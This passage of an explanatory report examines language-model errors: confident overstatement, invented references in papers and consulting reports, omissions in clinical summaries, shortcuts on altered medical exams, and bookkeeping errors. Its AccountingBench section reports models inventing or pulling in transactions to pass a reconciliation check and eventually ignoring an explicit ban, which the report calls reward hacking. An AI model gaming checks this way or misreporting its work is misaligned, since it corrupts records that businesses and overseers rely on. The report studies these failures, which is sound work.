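*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty. The models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. This is good evidence that reward models favour confident answers. But the tests used question answering, and dropping a hedge from a summary is not quite the same as giving a wrong answer confidently.

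Readers don't seem to want such wording when asked. Peters and colleagues asked people how best to report that a treatment had worked in a study. 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clear and confident. DeepSeek mostly chose the same wording as the humans. The survey weakens the explanation that raters' preferences lead models to overstate findings, but it doesn't refute it, because people may prefer caution when they consider a single sentence and still reward the surer-sounding answer when they quickly compare two long ones.

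Peters and Chin-Yee see some support for it in ChatGPT-4.5, a preview release that overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This evidence is weak, because Claude 3.7, a finished product, had almost the same count (40 against 41).

#### Whether this is a learned shortcut

If raters' preferences explain overstatement, then it is a shortcut that models learned because confident wording predicted high ratings in training. The evidence for this is fairly strong in reward models. *One Bias After Another* varied only the expression of uncertainty and found that the reward models' preferences changed. A correction aimed at that feature reduced the bias in every model tested.

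Nobody has shown the same for the models that write the summaries. To test it, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same material, with ratings that favour confident wording for one copy and ignore it for the other, and then compare how often each broadens an abstract's claims. The cause is still unknown, but the results with Luna and Sonnet 5 narrow the possibilities. Both models wrote accurate conclusions much more often once they had the documents and clear instructions, so at least part of the overstatement comes from the models' default behaviour rather than an inability to describe limited evidence.

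## Invented sources in papers and consulting reports

Language models can cite papers that don't exist. Nature (2026) describes a reference that alarmed the researcher Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 but never formally published. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, a code that identifies a publication, did not lead to the preprint.

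Invented references are easier to count than most hallucinations, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), and from PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed journal articles.

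### Counting titles that match nothing

A program looked up each title in an index built from two large databases of publications and found a match for 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic references and repaired badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

Some titles with no match even then were real, for example because of a formatting error or because the databases didn't cover the work. Such failures are older than language models, and their rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the earlier rate as a baseline and attribute only the excess to language models. Leaving out the details of their statistical model, the calculation is

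share invented = share unmatched now − share unmatched before language models

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 references had no match before language models and 14 have none now. An estimated 4 in 1,000 are then invented, but the calculation doesn't show which of the 14 they are. Each of the 14 has about a 29% chance of being invented, so an unmatched title is a reason to look for the work but weak grounds for accusing whoever cited it.

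The table shows the estimates for August 2025, the last month of arXiv data.

| Archive | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues extended these trends to December and estimated 146,932 invented references in the four archives for 2025. That total is less exact than it looks, because the researchers checked only a tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers and must have scaled up the result. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August figure.

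The team considers the total a lower bound, mainly because it looked only for titles that don't exist. A real title with the wrong authors counted as a match. So did a title cited by several papers in Google Scholar, even if no database listed the work itself. An invented reference that other authors had copied could therefore pass, and the team found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations in other papers.

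The estimate would be too high if ordinary mismatches had also become more common since 2022. But invented references were more frequent in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing, and in arXiv subfields where such signs were common (a correlation of 0.44). This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had none rose by only 0.1 points. Authors probably accepted a model's list of mostly real references without checking every entry. The problem was worse in papers by one author or a small team, and last authors on affected arXiv papers had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on similar papers. Newer researchers are less likely to notice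 that a title in their field is unfamiliar. Real people named in invented references tended to be unusually prominent, which makes the references look more plausible.

### What moderators and journals missed

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, but they rejected a disproportionate number of the affected papers, presumably because these had other faults. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in rejected papers were invented, an estimated 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers.

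The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure excludes any papers that editors rejected because of their references, so journals may catch somewhat more than 14.7%. The survival rate was clearly lower only in the top tenth of journals by impact, and showed no consistent trend across the middle.

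An invented reference does not always mean that the research is wrong. After the detection company GPTZero reported invented references in papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference, the organisers replied that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated", according to Fortune (2026). An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. But a reader who can't find the cited work can't tell whether the reference contains a formatting error or the claim is unsupported.

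### Reports by Deloitte, KPMG and PwC

Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, three of the Big Four accounting firms, have published reports with invented material in the text as well as in the reference list. Deloitte's report was advice that a government had paid for, and the KPMG and PwC reports were publicity. Since none of them was a set of audited accounts, they provide little evidence about the quality of the firms' audits. A later section covers errors in company accounts.

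#### Deloitte

The Australian government paid Deloitte's Australian firm A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for a 237-page report on welfare compliance, published in July 2025. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a title far outside her field. Rudge concluded that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". The report also cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quote from a federal court judge.

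Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. A revised version removed the invented material and disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Deloitte said the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but the client had paid for findings it could check, and an invented quotation from a judgment makes a legal argument look better supported than it is.

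#### KPMG

In October 2025, KPMG International published a report on how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the report's 45 references pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 altered the title or other details of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells the software it used, so it has an interest in finding errors. But the *Financial Times* verified the findings, and the organisations in the report's case studies confirmed the most serious ones. Umesh (2026) reports in *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* that organisations called KPMG's descriptions of their AI agents "factually incorrect" (the bank UBS), "not accurate" (Swiss Federal Railways) and "misleading" (Transport for London). KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026.

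GPTZero also checked whether the 33 sources it could trace supported KPMG's claims. It judged that 12 did, 7 did in part and 14 did not. One of the 14 was a Dutch phone company's customer story in which the "agents" were human employees. Another was a railway's 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

Checking that a title was real was a poor way to tell whether the claim was true. The reference for the UBS case study gave the correct title of a real article, but the article did not describe the AI agents in KPMG's account. The reference for a case study on the carmaker Škoda had the wrong title and date, but the page it apparently referred to supported the claim. A check like the one Zhao and colleagues ran on papers would have passed the UBS reference and might have flagged the Škoda one.

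#### PwC

In July 2026, GPTZero published the PwC instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, which covers four reports by the firm's Middle East branch. *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors* (Umesh, 2026) describes them as papers meant to help partners win consulting work, and notes that the *Financial Times* verified these findings too. GPTZero classed only four references as fake, but many of the claims it checked were not supported by the cited source. According to one report, China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the source put the number at 3.58 million in 2024. The 13 million figure appears to be the number of electric cars sold there since 2010.

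Another report promoted "Citizen Pulse", an AI system for collecting citizens' opinions, and named Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users. GPTZero found no public evidence that any of them used it. The name may not be a pure invention, since PwC's Australian firm apparently used it between 2018 and 2023, but seemingly for ordinary surveys.

The Decoder reports that PwC Middle East told the *Financial Times* it took accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". Only a few references were fake, so "a limited number" is accurate, but correcting a reference doesn't help if no source supports the claim.

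EY Canada, part of the fourth large firm, recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of the report's references were hallucinated, according to AB magazine.

Only Deloitte's revised report disclosed which AI service was used. The evidence of AI use in the other reports is less direct. One web address in a PwC report contained a tag naming ChatGPT as its origin, and KPMG's references repeatedly contained titles reworded in a way that people rarely reword them. GPTZero also cites its own detector's scores for AI-written text, but these add little evidence beyond the errors themselves.

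### Why a model guesses

In experiments between 2023 and 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models generated were invented. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares the model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of naming the right paper. Its expected scores are:

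Guess: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2
"I don't know": 0

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for L = 3.

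Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviews give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they can end up favouring models that guess, even without intending to.

The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests how this could happen. The researchers asked four models 4,326 factual questions, then added a simple safeguard: the model answered each question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. Based on the published scores, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably prefer the safer version, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank it lower.

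Kalai and colleagues propose stating a test's scoring in the question, so that a model can guess only when the risk is worth taking. With the scoring stated, the safeguard improved results for all four models, even when wrong answers carried no penalty. For the no-penalty case, however, the researchers had changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers and never withhold one. With this change, the safeguard no longer lowered the number of right answers.

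#### Why references in particular

The same researchers have a separate argument about rare facts, but it poorly explains invented references. They show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Published papers usually appear many times, in other papers' reference lists and on their authors' websites, so by this argument a model should seldom invent references.

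Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the model lacks the correct reference because it stores titles poorly, and the scoring leads it to write a plausible one anyway.

#### Objections

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. One way to separate them is to compare questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model knows similarly little in both cases, but the honest response differs.

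*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a broader objection, arguing that better scoring can't work because a model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. The two-answer safeguard is evidence against this. It removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only about a seventh of its right ones, so the model's answers do contain some information about when it is wrong. But the objection still has some force. When wrong answers lost three or nine points and the question stated the penalty, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

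Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, calls new scoring necessary but not sufficient. According to an article in Live Science, a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of questions might lose its users. That seems plausible for casual questions but less convincing for references, because an author who asks for ten sources is better off with six real ones than with the same six plus four invented ones.

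### How guessing differs from a sentence-pattern shortcut

An invented reference can look right because it has the usual form, with authors, a title, a journal and a year. A model that invents references because guessing is rewarded has a different fault from the one in the experiment on syntactic templates, where a model linked a sentence pattern with a kind of answer. That shortcut depends on a feature of the input, so changing the sentence pattern should change the answer. A model that guesses because of the reward should do so however the user phrases the request, and training it on more varied sentences would not remove the reward.

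The penalty for a wrong answer should affect how a model behaves. Kalai and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often when the question included a higher penalty. This shows that the models can adjust their guessing to the stakes, but it doesn't prove that they learned to guess because of test scores.

Nobody has published an explanation of the errors in the consulting reports, and a language model guessing from memory may not account for all of them. Most of KPMG's references loosely matched real web pages, so an AI search tool probably found the pages and reworded their titles. Software that copied each title directly from the page would have prevented that error, but not the false claim about UBS. Somebody could have caught that claim only by comparing it with the article or asking the bank.

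## Summaries of patients' records

Patients' records are private, so outsiders can't check summaries of them as they could check the consulting firms' references, most of which were to public sources. An error in a summary will usually remain unless a clinician compares the summary with the record. According to *OmitEHR* (2026), health systems increasingly use language models to summarise records, with tools from the record-software company Epic and from the hospitals at Stanford and Penn. Related products called AI scribes draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. Both kinds of tool can hallucinate, and both can omit information in the source that the reader needed.

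### Errors counted sentence by sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They all worked for Tortus AI, which had its own note-writing product. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 in 18 configurations of prompt and workflow, each on 25 consultations, mostly mock appointments with a family doctor. Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

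Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors also found 1,712 omissions. On average, each note had about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, a ratio of nine to one. The paper reports an omission rate of 3.45%, but comparing this with the 1.47% understates how much more common omissions were, because the 3.45% is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, many of which presumably didn't belong in a note.

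The doctors marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They marked 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (17%) as major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true per error, but the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

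For major errors, the team then combined two further grades, adapted from safety protocols for medical devices. The first measured the worst plausible consequence, from brief upset for one patient to the death of several. The second measured how often the error occurred, from under 1% to over 90%. A trial of 25 notes is too small to establish the lowest of these frequency grades. If 11% of notes had a certain error, a sample of 25 would still contain no examples of it about 5% of the time.

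### What changed the rates

Changes to the prompt and workflow had large effects. The table shows the totals for 25 notes in five of the configurations.

| Configuration | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 9, of which 4 major | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with detailed rules (8) | 1 major; minor not stated | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note (5) | 54, of which 25 major | 47 | 188 |
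| Fixed data fields (6) | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed data fields with detailed rules (11) | 3, of which 2 major | 0 | 54 |

The detailed rules included instructions to record important negative findings such as the absence of fever, state whether the patient had drug allergies and keep any quantities. The prompt in experiment 3 had instead contained a warning that every decision was "life or death". Specific instructions seem to have worked better than a general demand for accuracy, as they did for research summaries, though the team changed several parts of the prompt at once.

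In experiment 5, the model extracted the facts from the transcript before it wrote the note, which was meant to help. The experiment produced six times as many hallucinations as experiment 3, and more than a quarter of all those in the study. One possible reason is that the model wrote the note from the extracted facts, so it could not recover anything lost or distorted in the first step. The overall rate of 1.47% therefore depends heavily on which experiments the team ran, and it isn't the error rate of any one product.

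Asgari and colleagues say that their best configurations made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But they compared only their major errors with that study's total. With minor omissions included, experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions per note and experiment 11 had 2.2, which is still fewer than four but by a much smaller margin. Notes written by the team's own clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The team also refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to score them, so the best results may not hold for new patients.

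### How small rates add up

A doctor relies on the whole note, so the chance that a note contains any error matters more than the rate per sentence. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent of one another, the probability that a note of n sentences has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, the chance that a 50-sentence note contains at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.9853⁵⁰, or about 52%, assuming that sentences are independent. Major hallucinations occurred in 84 of 12,999 sentences (0.65%), so the chance of at least one major hallucination in such a note is about 28%. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, for which the same formula gives 35% and 17%.

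Errors in a note are unlikely to be independent, because one misunderstanding can affect several sentences. If a model gets the date of an operation wrong, it may also misdate every event that it counts from the operation. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, surgeons gave 35 low ratings for correctness, and 26 of these were for cases that the researchers first interpreted as errors in counting the days since surgery. Long or confused consultations probably produce more errors than simple ones.

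When hallucinations cluster in the same notes, fewer notes contain any, but the affected notes contain more. The average stays at 0.74 hallucinations per 50-sentence note. If hallucinations always came in threes, at most a quarter of these notes would contain any, compared with about half if they occurred independently.

Errors can also concentrate in certain kinds of fact. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on a procedure that removes clots from the brain's arteries. Two details, the side of the body and the name of the reopened vessel, accounted for three quarters of the hallucinations. A doctor with little time can therefore check those details first.

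In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the notes of 100 emergency patients who went home the same visit. Reviewers found a hallucination in 42% of the summaries, an omission in 47% and a distorted fact in 10%. A third had no errors. These are shares of whole summaries, so they don't rely on any assumption that errors are independent. If the three kinds of error were independent, 28% of the summaries would have had none, so errors may have clustered slightly, though a difference this small could easily be chance.

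Few of these errors were dangerous. A senior emergency doctor scored each one's potential harm from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The researchers' privacy software had removed the diagnosis from the note, and GPT-4 filled the gap. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations listed in the paper came from such gaps, which a complete hospital record would not have. The other two serious errors were omissions, one of a stroke alert and the other of an eye pressure measurement.

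### A summary tool inside a hospital's record system

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at UC San Diego Health of Epic's summary tool, which is available to hospitals. In August and September 2024, before the hospital put the tool into use, ten physicians tried it on recent patients' records. They rated 208 summaries, 133 of them positively, and commented on 147.

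The comments included 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints about missing information and only 5 about hallucinations or other false statements. In one case, the summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered.

One of the five false statements concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the error. Its discussion section says the summary substituted "severe" for "moderate", but the physician's comment, also printed in the paper, says the heart clinic had recorded severe stenosis and the summary called it moderate. The comment is the more direct evidence. It also describes the more worrying error, because severe stenosis often calls for a new valve, while doctors usually just monitor a moderate case.

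Some of the omissions were due to the tool's age. It used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, including its own summary. This limit came up in 27 comments, including a complaint that the tool had covered only two notes. The tool also gave emergency doctors and family doctors the same kind of summary, although they need different information from a record.

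Newer models can read far more text, but their summaries still leave a lot out. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten models on artificial patient records and found almost no hallucinations, but even with the best prompts, summaries of a patient's whole record missed between 45% and 62% of the relevant findings. Any summary has to leave something out, and these percentages depend on what counted as relevant. Still, they suggest that being able to read more text won't solve the problem by itself.

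#### What complaints can and cannot measure

The 46 complaints about omissions don't give an error rate, because nobody checked every summary against the record. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such counts. In AI-drafted notes where a reviewer had complained of an omission, an automated judge found 27% of the relevant facts missing, compared with 25% in the other notes. Notes with complaints about hallucinations had a lower measured rate of unsupported sentences than the rest (4.5% against 8.5%), though there were only 23 such notes. Either the reviewers or the judge missed many errors, or they used different definitions of an error.

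*One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes in use and found that omissions did not dominate the errors. Their share was much smaller than in earlier audits, one of which had put it at 76%. The researchers flagged 1,284 possible omissions in a targeted search, but only 6.1% were confirmed when challenged, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. Counts that don't challenge flagged omissions may include many that aren't real.

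Kahl and colleagues advise physicians to treat a summary as a starting point. They also say that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination, but research on doctors who review AI-drafted notes only partly supports this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted and about the same share of the planted omissions. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Hospitals that rely on doctors to correct the drafts should therefore expect them to miss many errors of both kinds.

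### Why reported rates differ so much

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of this spread arises because some studies count sentences and others count summaries. Asgari found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, while Williams found them in 42% of summaries. If errors were independent, Asgari's rate would put at least one hallucination in about 35% of 29-sentence notes.

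The measured hallucination rate also depends on how hallucination is defined. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) had a language model grade notes from 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. The strict set required notes to match the transcript closely, so the model counted "postprandial pain" as a hallucination when the patient had said "pain after I eat". It also flagged notes that used a drug's generic name in place of the brand name. The measured rate was 35.2% under the strict instructions and 9.1% under instructions that allowed such translations, which was close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found. When a hospital compares two products by their published rates, the difference may therefore come from the definitions used.

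Very few studies test a tool at a second hospital. A review led by Bednarczyk (2025), cited by Khoruzhaya and colleagues, covered 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two tested a system on data from an institution or group of patients not used in its development, and only one analysed the risks to patients. Half of the studies used data from intensive care, and 87% covered only English text.

Kahl and colleagues expect their findings to apply across the country because every hospital gets the same tool with the same prompt. But hospitals differ in their abbreviations, note templates and how much old text their doctors copy forward. These differences change P(x), the mix of inputs, and a standard prompt does not prevent that.

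### Exam questions with something changed

None of these studies determined why the models made errors. The direct evidence that models use shortcuts in medicine comes from exams, on which they do extremely well. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95% and 98% on Japan's national medical exam. Other researchers have altered exam questions to find out what such scores depend on.

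#### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical collection and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. A model that works out the answer itself should choose the new option, because the original answer is no longer listed.

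All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both reasoning models, fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and from 95.6% to 79.4%, respectively. Llama-3.3-70B dropped the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns.

That is plausible, but the altered questions may also be harder. Someone who half remembers a treatment can often pick it out of a list, but choosing "none" takes enough confidence to reject every other option. The study included no human participants, so it can't show how much doctors' scores would have fallen. McCoy and colleagues did compare models with people in their work on word overlap, which is one reason their evidence is stronger.

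*From Small to Large* (2026) removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. On 2,576 questions, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 percentage points. Some of this drop is to be expected, since recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. But a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well a model will do without a list of answers to choose from, which is the normal situation in a hospital.

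#### Removing the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the scans, photographs and slides that accompanied medical questions. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. A good score without the pictures can be legitimate, because the written description of the case may be enough for a diagnosis.

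The researchers therefore picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Guessing among the five options would score 20% on average, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want. The prompt told the models to reply with only an option, so the other models had little room to say they couldn't answer.

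Gu and colleagues also replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell steadily, reaching 20% when all four were new. The case and the correct answer had not changed, so the model's advantage must have come from the original wrong options. Exam writers choose these to resemble the right answer, and a model could learn to pick the option that has most in common with the others. It may also have seen some of the questions in training. With the image, the same replacements raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, as one would expect when the wrong options are easy to rule out.

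This is good evidence of a shortcut, but only for questions without their images. GPT-5 did much better with the images, so it clearly made some use of them.

#### Newer models

Later models behave similarly. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six sets of questions about images or video, three of them medical. Without the images or video, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores on average. Lucky guesses account for part of that. On Gu's 175 questions, guessing alone would have earned about 30% of GPT-5's score.

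The same team trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-back questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models that were given the images and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must therefore contain strong clues to the answers. The held-back questions had the same clues as the training set, as with the stars and moons in the first section, so the test could not expose the shortcut. The result doesn't prove that the larger models used these clues when they had the X-rays, but their scores don't rule it out.

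Asadi and colleagues also found that models often describe pictures they never received. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of non-existent scans and photographs, 200 times each, and it frequently reported serious conditions, including heart attacks and skin cancer. If a picture fails to upload, a model could therefore give an alarming diagnosis without indicating that the picture was missing.

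### What exams reveal about summaries

An exam score is reasonable evidence that a model knows medical terms and facts, which it needs to understand a record. But an exam question is short, and its writer has already selected the relevant details. Summarising a record requires finding those details among years of notes and deciding which ones the next doctor needs. Exams don't test this skill, so a model could score 97% on one and still leave out the kidney transplant assessment.

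The altered exams don't show that shortcuts cause errors in summaries either, since a summary has no answer options to exploit. But some of the errors Williams and colleagues found do seem to come from a learned pattern. Of the 48 hallucinations, 27 were invented follow-up appointments, instructions to continue medication or advice on when to return to hospital. Discharge summaries usually contain these, which may be why GPT-4 added them despite being instructed not to add anything that wasn't in the note.

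Researchers could check this with a perturbation test, which makes a controlled change to the input. They could take notes that mention a follow-up appointment, delete every reference to it and ask for a new summary. If the appointment still appeared, it could not have come from the note. To find out whether the type of document was responsible, they could ask for a plain list of facts from the same note and see whether the appointment disappeared. For the heart patient, they could change "severe" to "moderate" throughout the record, leave everything else the same and see whether the summary changes to match.

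## Bookkeeping and figures in company accounts

An error in a company's books becomes part of the company's financial record, whereas a doctor who gets a bad summary can still go back to the patient's record. Each account's closing balance in January is its opening balance in February, so an uncorrected mistake affects every later set of figures. Accountants try to catch such mistakes when they close the books each month. They enter any missing transactions, assign each one to an account such as rent or sales, and compare the balances with bank statements and other documents.

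### One company's books, month after month

AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the accounting software start-up Penrose, had language models close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose doesn't necessarily benefit from high scores, because poor results for general-purpose models could help it sell a specialised product.

The models could search the company's records and write their own tools in Python. They also had the company's list of accounts and eight months of past entries, which showed how it had treated similar payments. Penrose cleared each model's working text every month, but the model could still look up its earlier decisions. Members of the team explained this in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces.

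After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those calculated by human accountants. In later months they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Claude and Grok 4 did best in the early months. Penrose's charts show only the most accurate of three runs for each model, so a typical run was probably less accurate.

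Each month, the models had to pass a check that their balances matched the company's bank statements and other records. When the numbers didn't match, some models invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones to close the gap. Penrose had explicitly prohibited this, which made false entries rarer at first, but the models eventually ignored the ban. In other cases, the opening bank balance differed from the bank's figure by more than $100,000, and the models either did nothing or first tried to fix it without removing duplicate entries, so the next month started from a worse position.

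Entries that force two balances to agree are common enough in accounting to have a name, "plugs", so Penrose was too generous in writing that a human accountant would never behave like this. The team thought most of the errors looked like reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure of success without doing the task it is supposed to measure. That fits the invented transactions well but is still an interpretation, which Penrose could test by removing the check and seeing whether the false entries stopped.

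### How one wrong entry carries forward

An invented example shows why early errors matter so much. On 1 January, a bakery pays $12,000 for an oven that should last four years. The correct entry adds $12,000 to the equipment account and subtracts it from cash. The bakery then moves $250 of the cost from equipment to expenses each month, which accountants call depreciation. If a model instead records the payment as a repair, the whole $12,000 becomes a January expense.

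| End of | Correct value of the oven | Value in the books | Total profit since January is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $11,750 | $0 | $11,750 |
| June | $10,500 | $0 | $10,500 |
| December | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| December of the second year | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |

Ignoring tax, the first year's profit is $9,000 too low. Profit in each of the next three years is $3,000 too high, because the books contain no depreciation for the oven. The balances are wrong until the end of the fourth year.

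Two of the standard checks miss this error. Bookkeepers record every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, and a trial balance checks that total debits equal total credits. They still do, because the model put the right amount in the wrong account. A bank reconciliation compares the cash account with the bank statement, and these also agree, because $12,000 did leave the bank. A comparison with last year may work better. If the bakery spent $3,000 on repairs last year and $15,000 this year, someone should ask why. In a chain that spends $600,000 a year on repairs, nobody would notice an extra $12,000.

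| Error | Trial balance | Bank reconciliation | Comparison with last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven recorded as a repair | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if repairs are usually small |
| Oven payment left out | Misses it | Catches it | May miss it |
| Debit of $12,000, credit to cash of $1,200 | Catches it | Catches it | May miss it |
| Invented $500 bank fee that closes a gap | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if fees are usually small |

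Most accounting software refuses an entry whose two sides differ, so a trial balance rarely catches much today.

Suppose the bakery pays a flour supplier $500 for an earlier bill and the model overlooks the payment. The bank balance is $500 lower than the books show, so the model makes up a bank fee to explain the difference. This resembles what happened in AccountingBench. The cash figure is now correct, but the books still show a debt to the supplier, and the bakery may pay it again. To find this error, someone has to compare the supplier's account in the books with the supplier's own statement. To find the error with the oven, someone has to read the invoice or compare the equipment list with what is in the kitchen.

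Comparing figures with earlier periods also doesn't reveal a mistake if those periods contain it too. The models in AccountingBench used past entries as a guide, which helps only if those entries are right. In one case, Claude recorded web hosting as a software subscription when it should have counted as a cost of sales. This doesn't change the final profit, but it overstates gross profit (sales minus the cost of sales). A model that copied the mistake every month would produce a steady figure that looked normal.

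Arithmetic errors are easier to fix than classification errors. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes FinBalance, a test in which models turned source documents into entries and then reported a balance sheet. The reported balance sheets differed greatly from those the models' own entries produced. A company can avoid this mismatch by having ordinary accounting software add up the entries, although the totals will still be wrong if an entry is in the wrong account.

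### Tests of newer models

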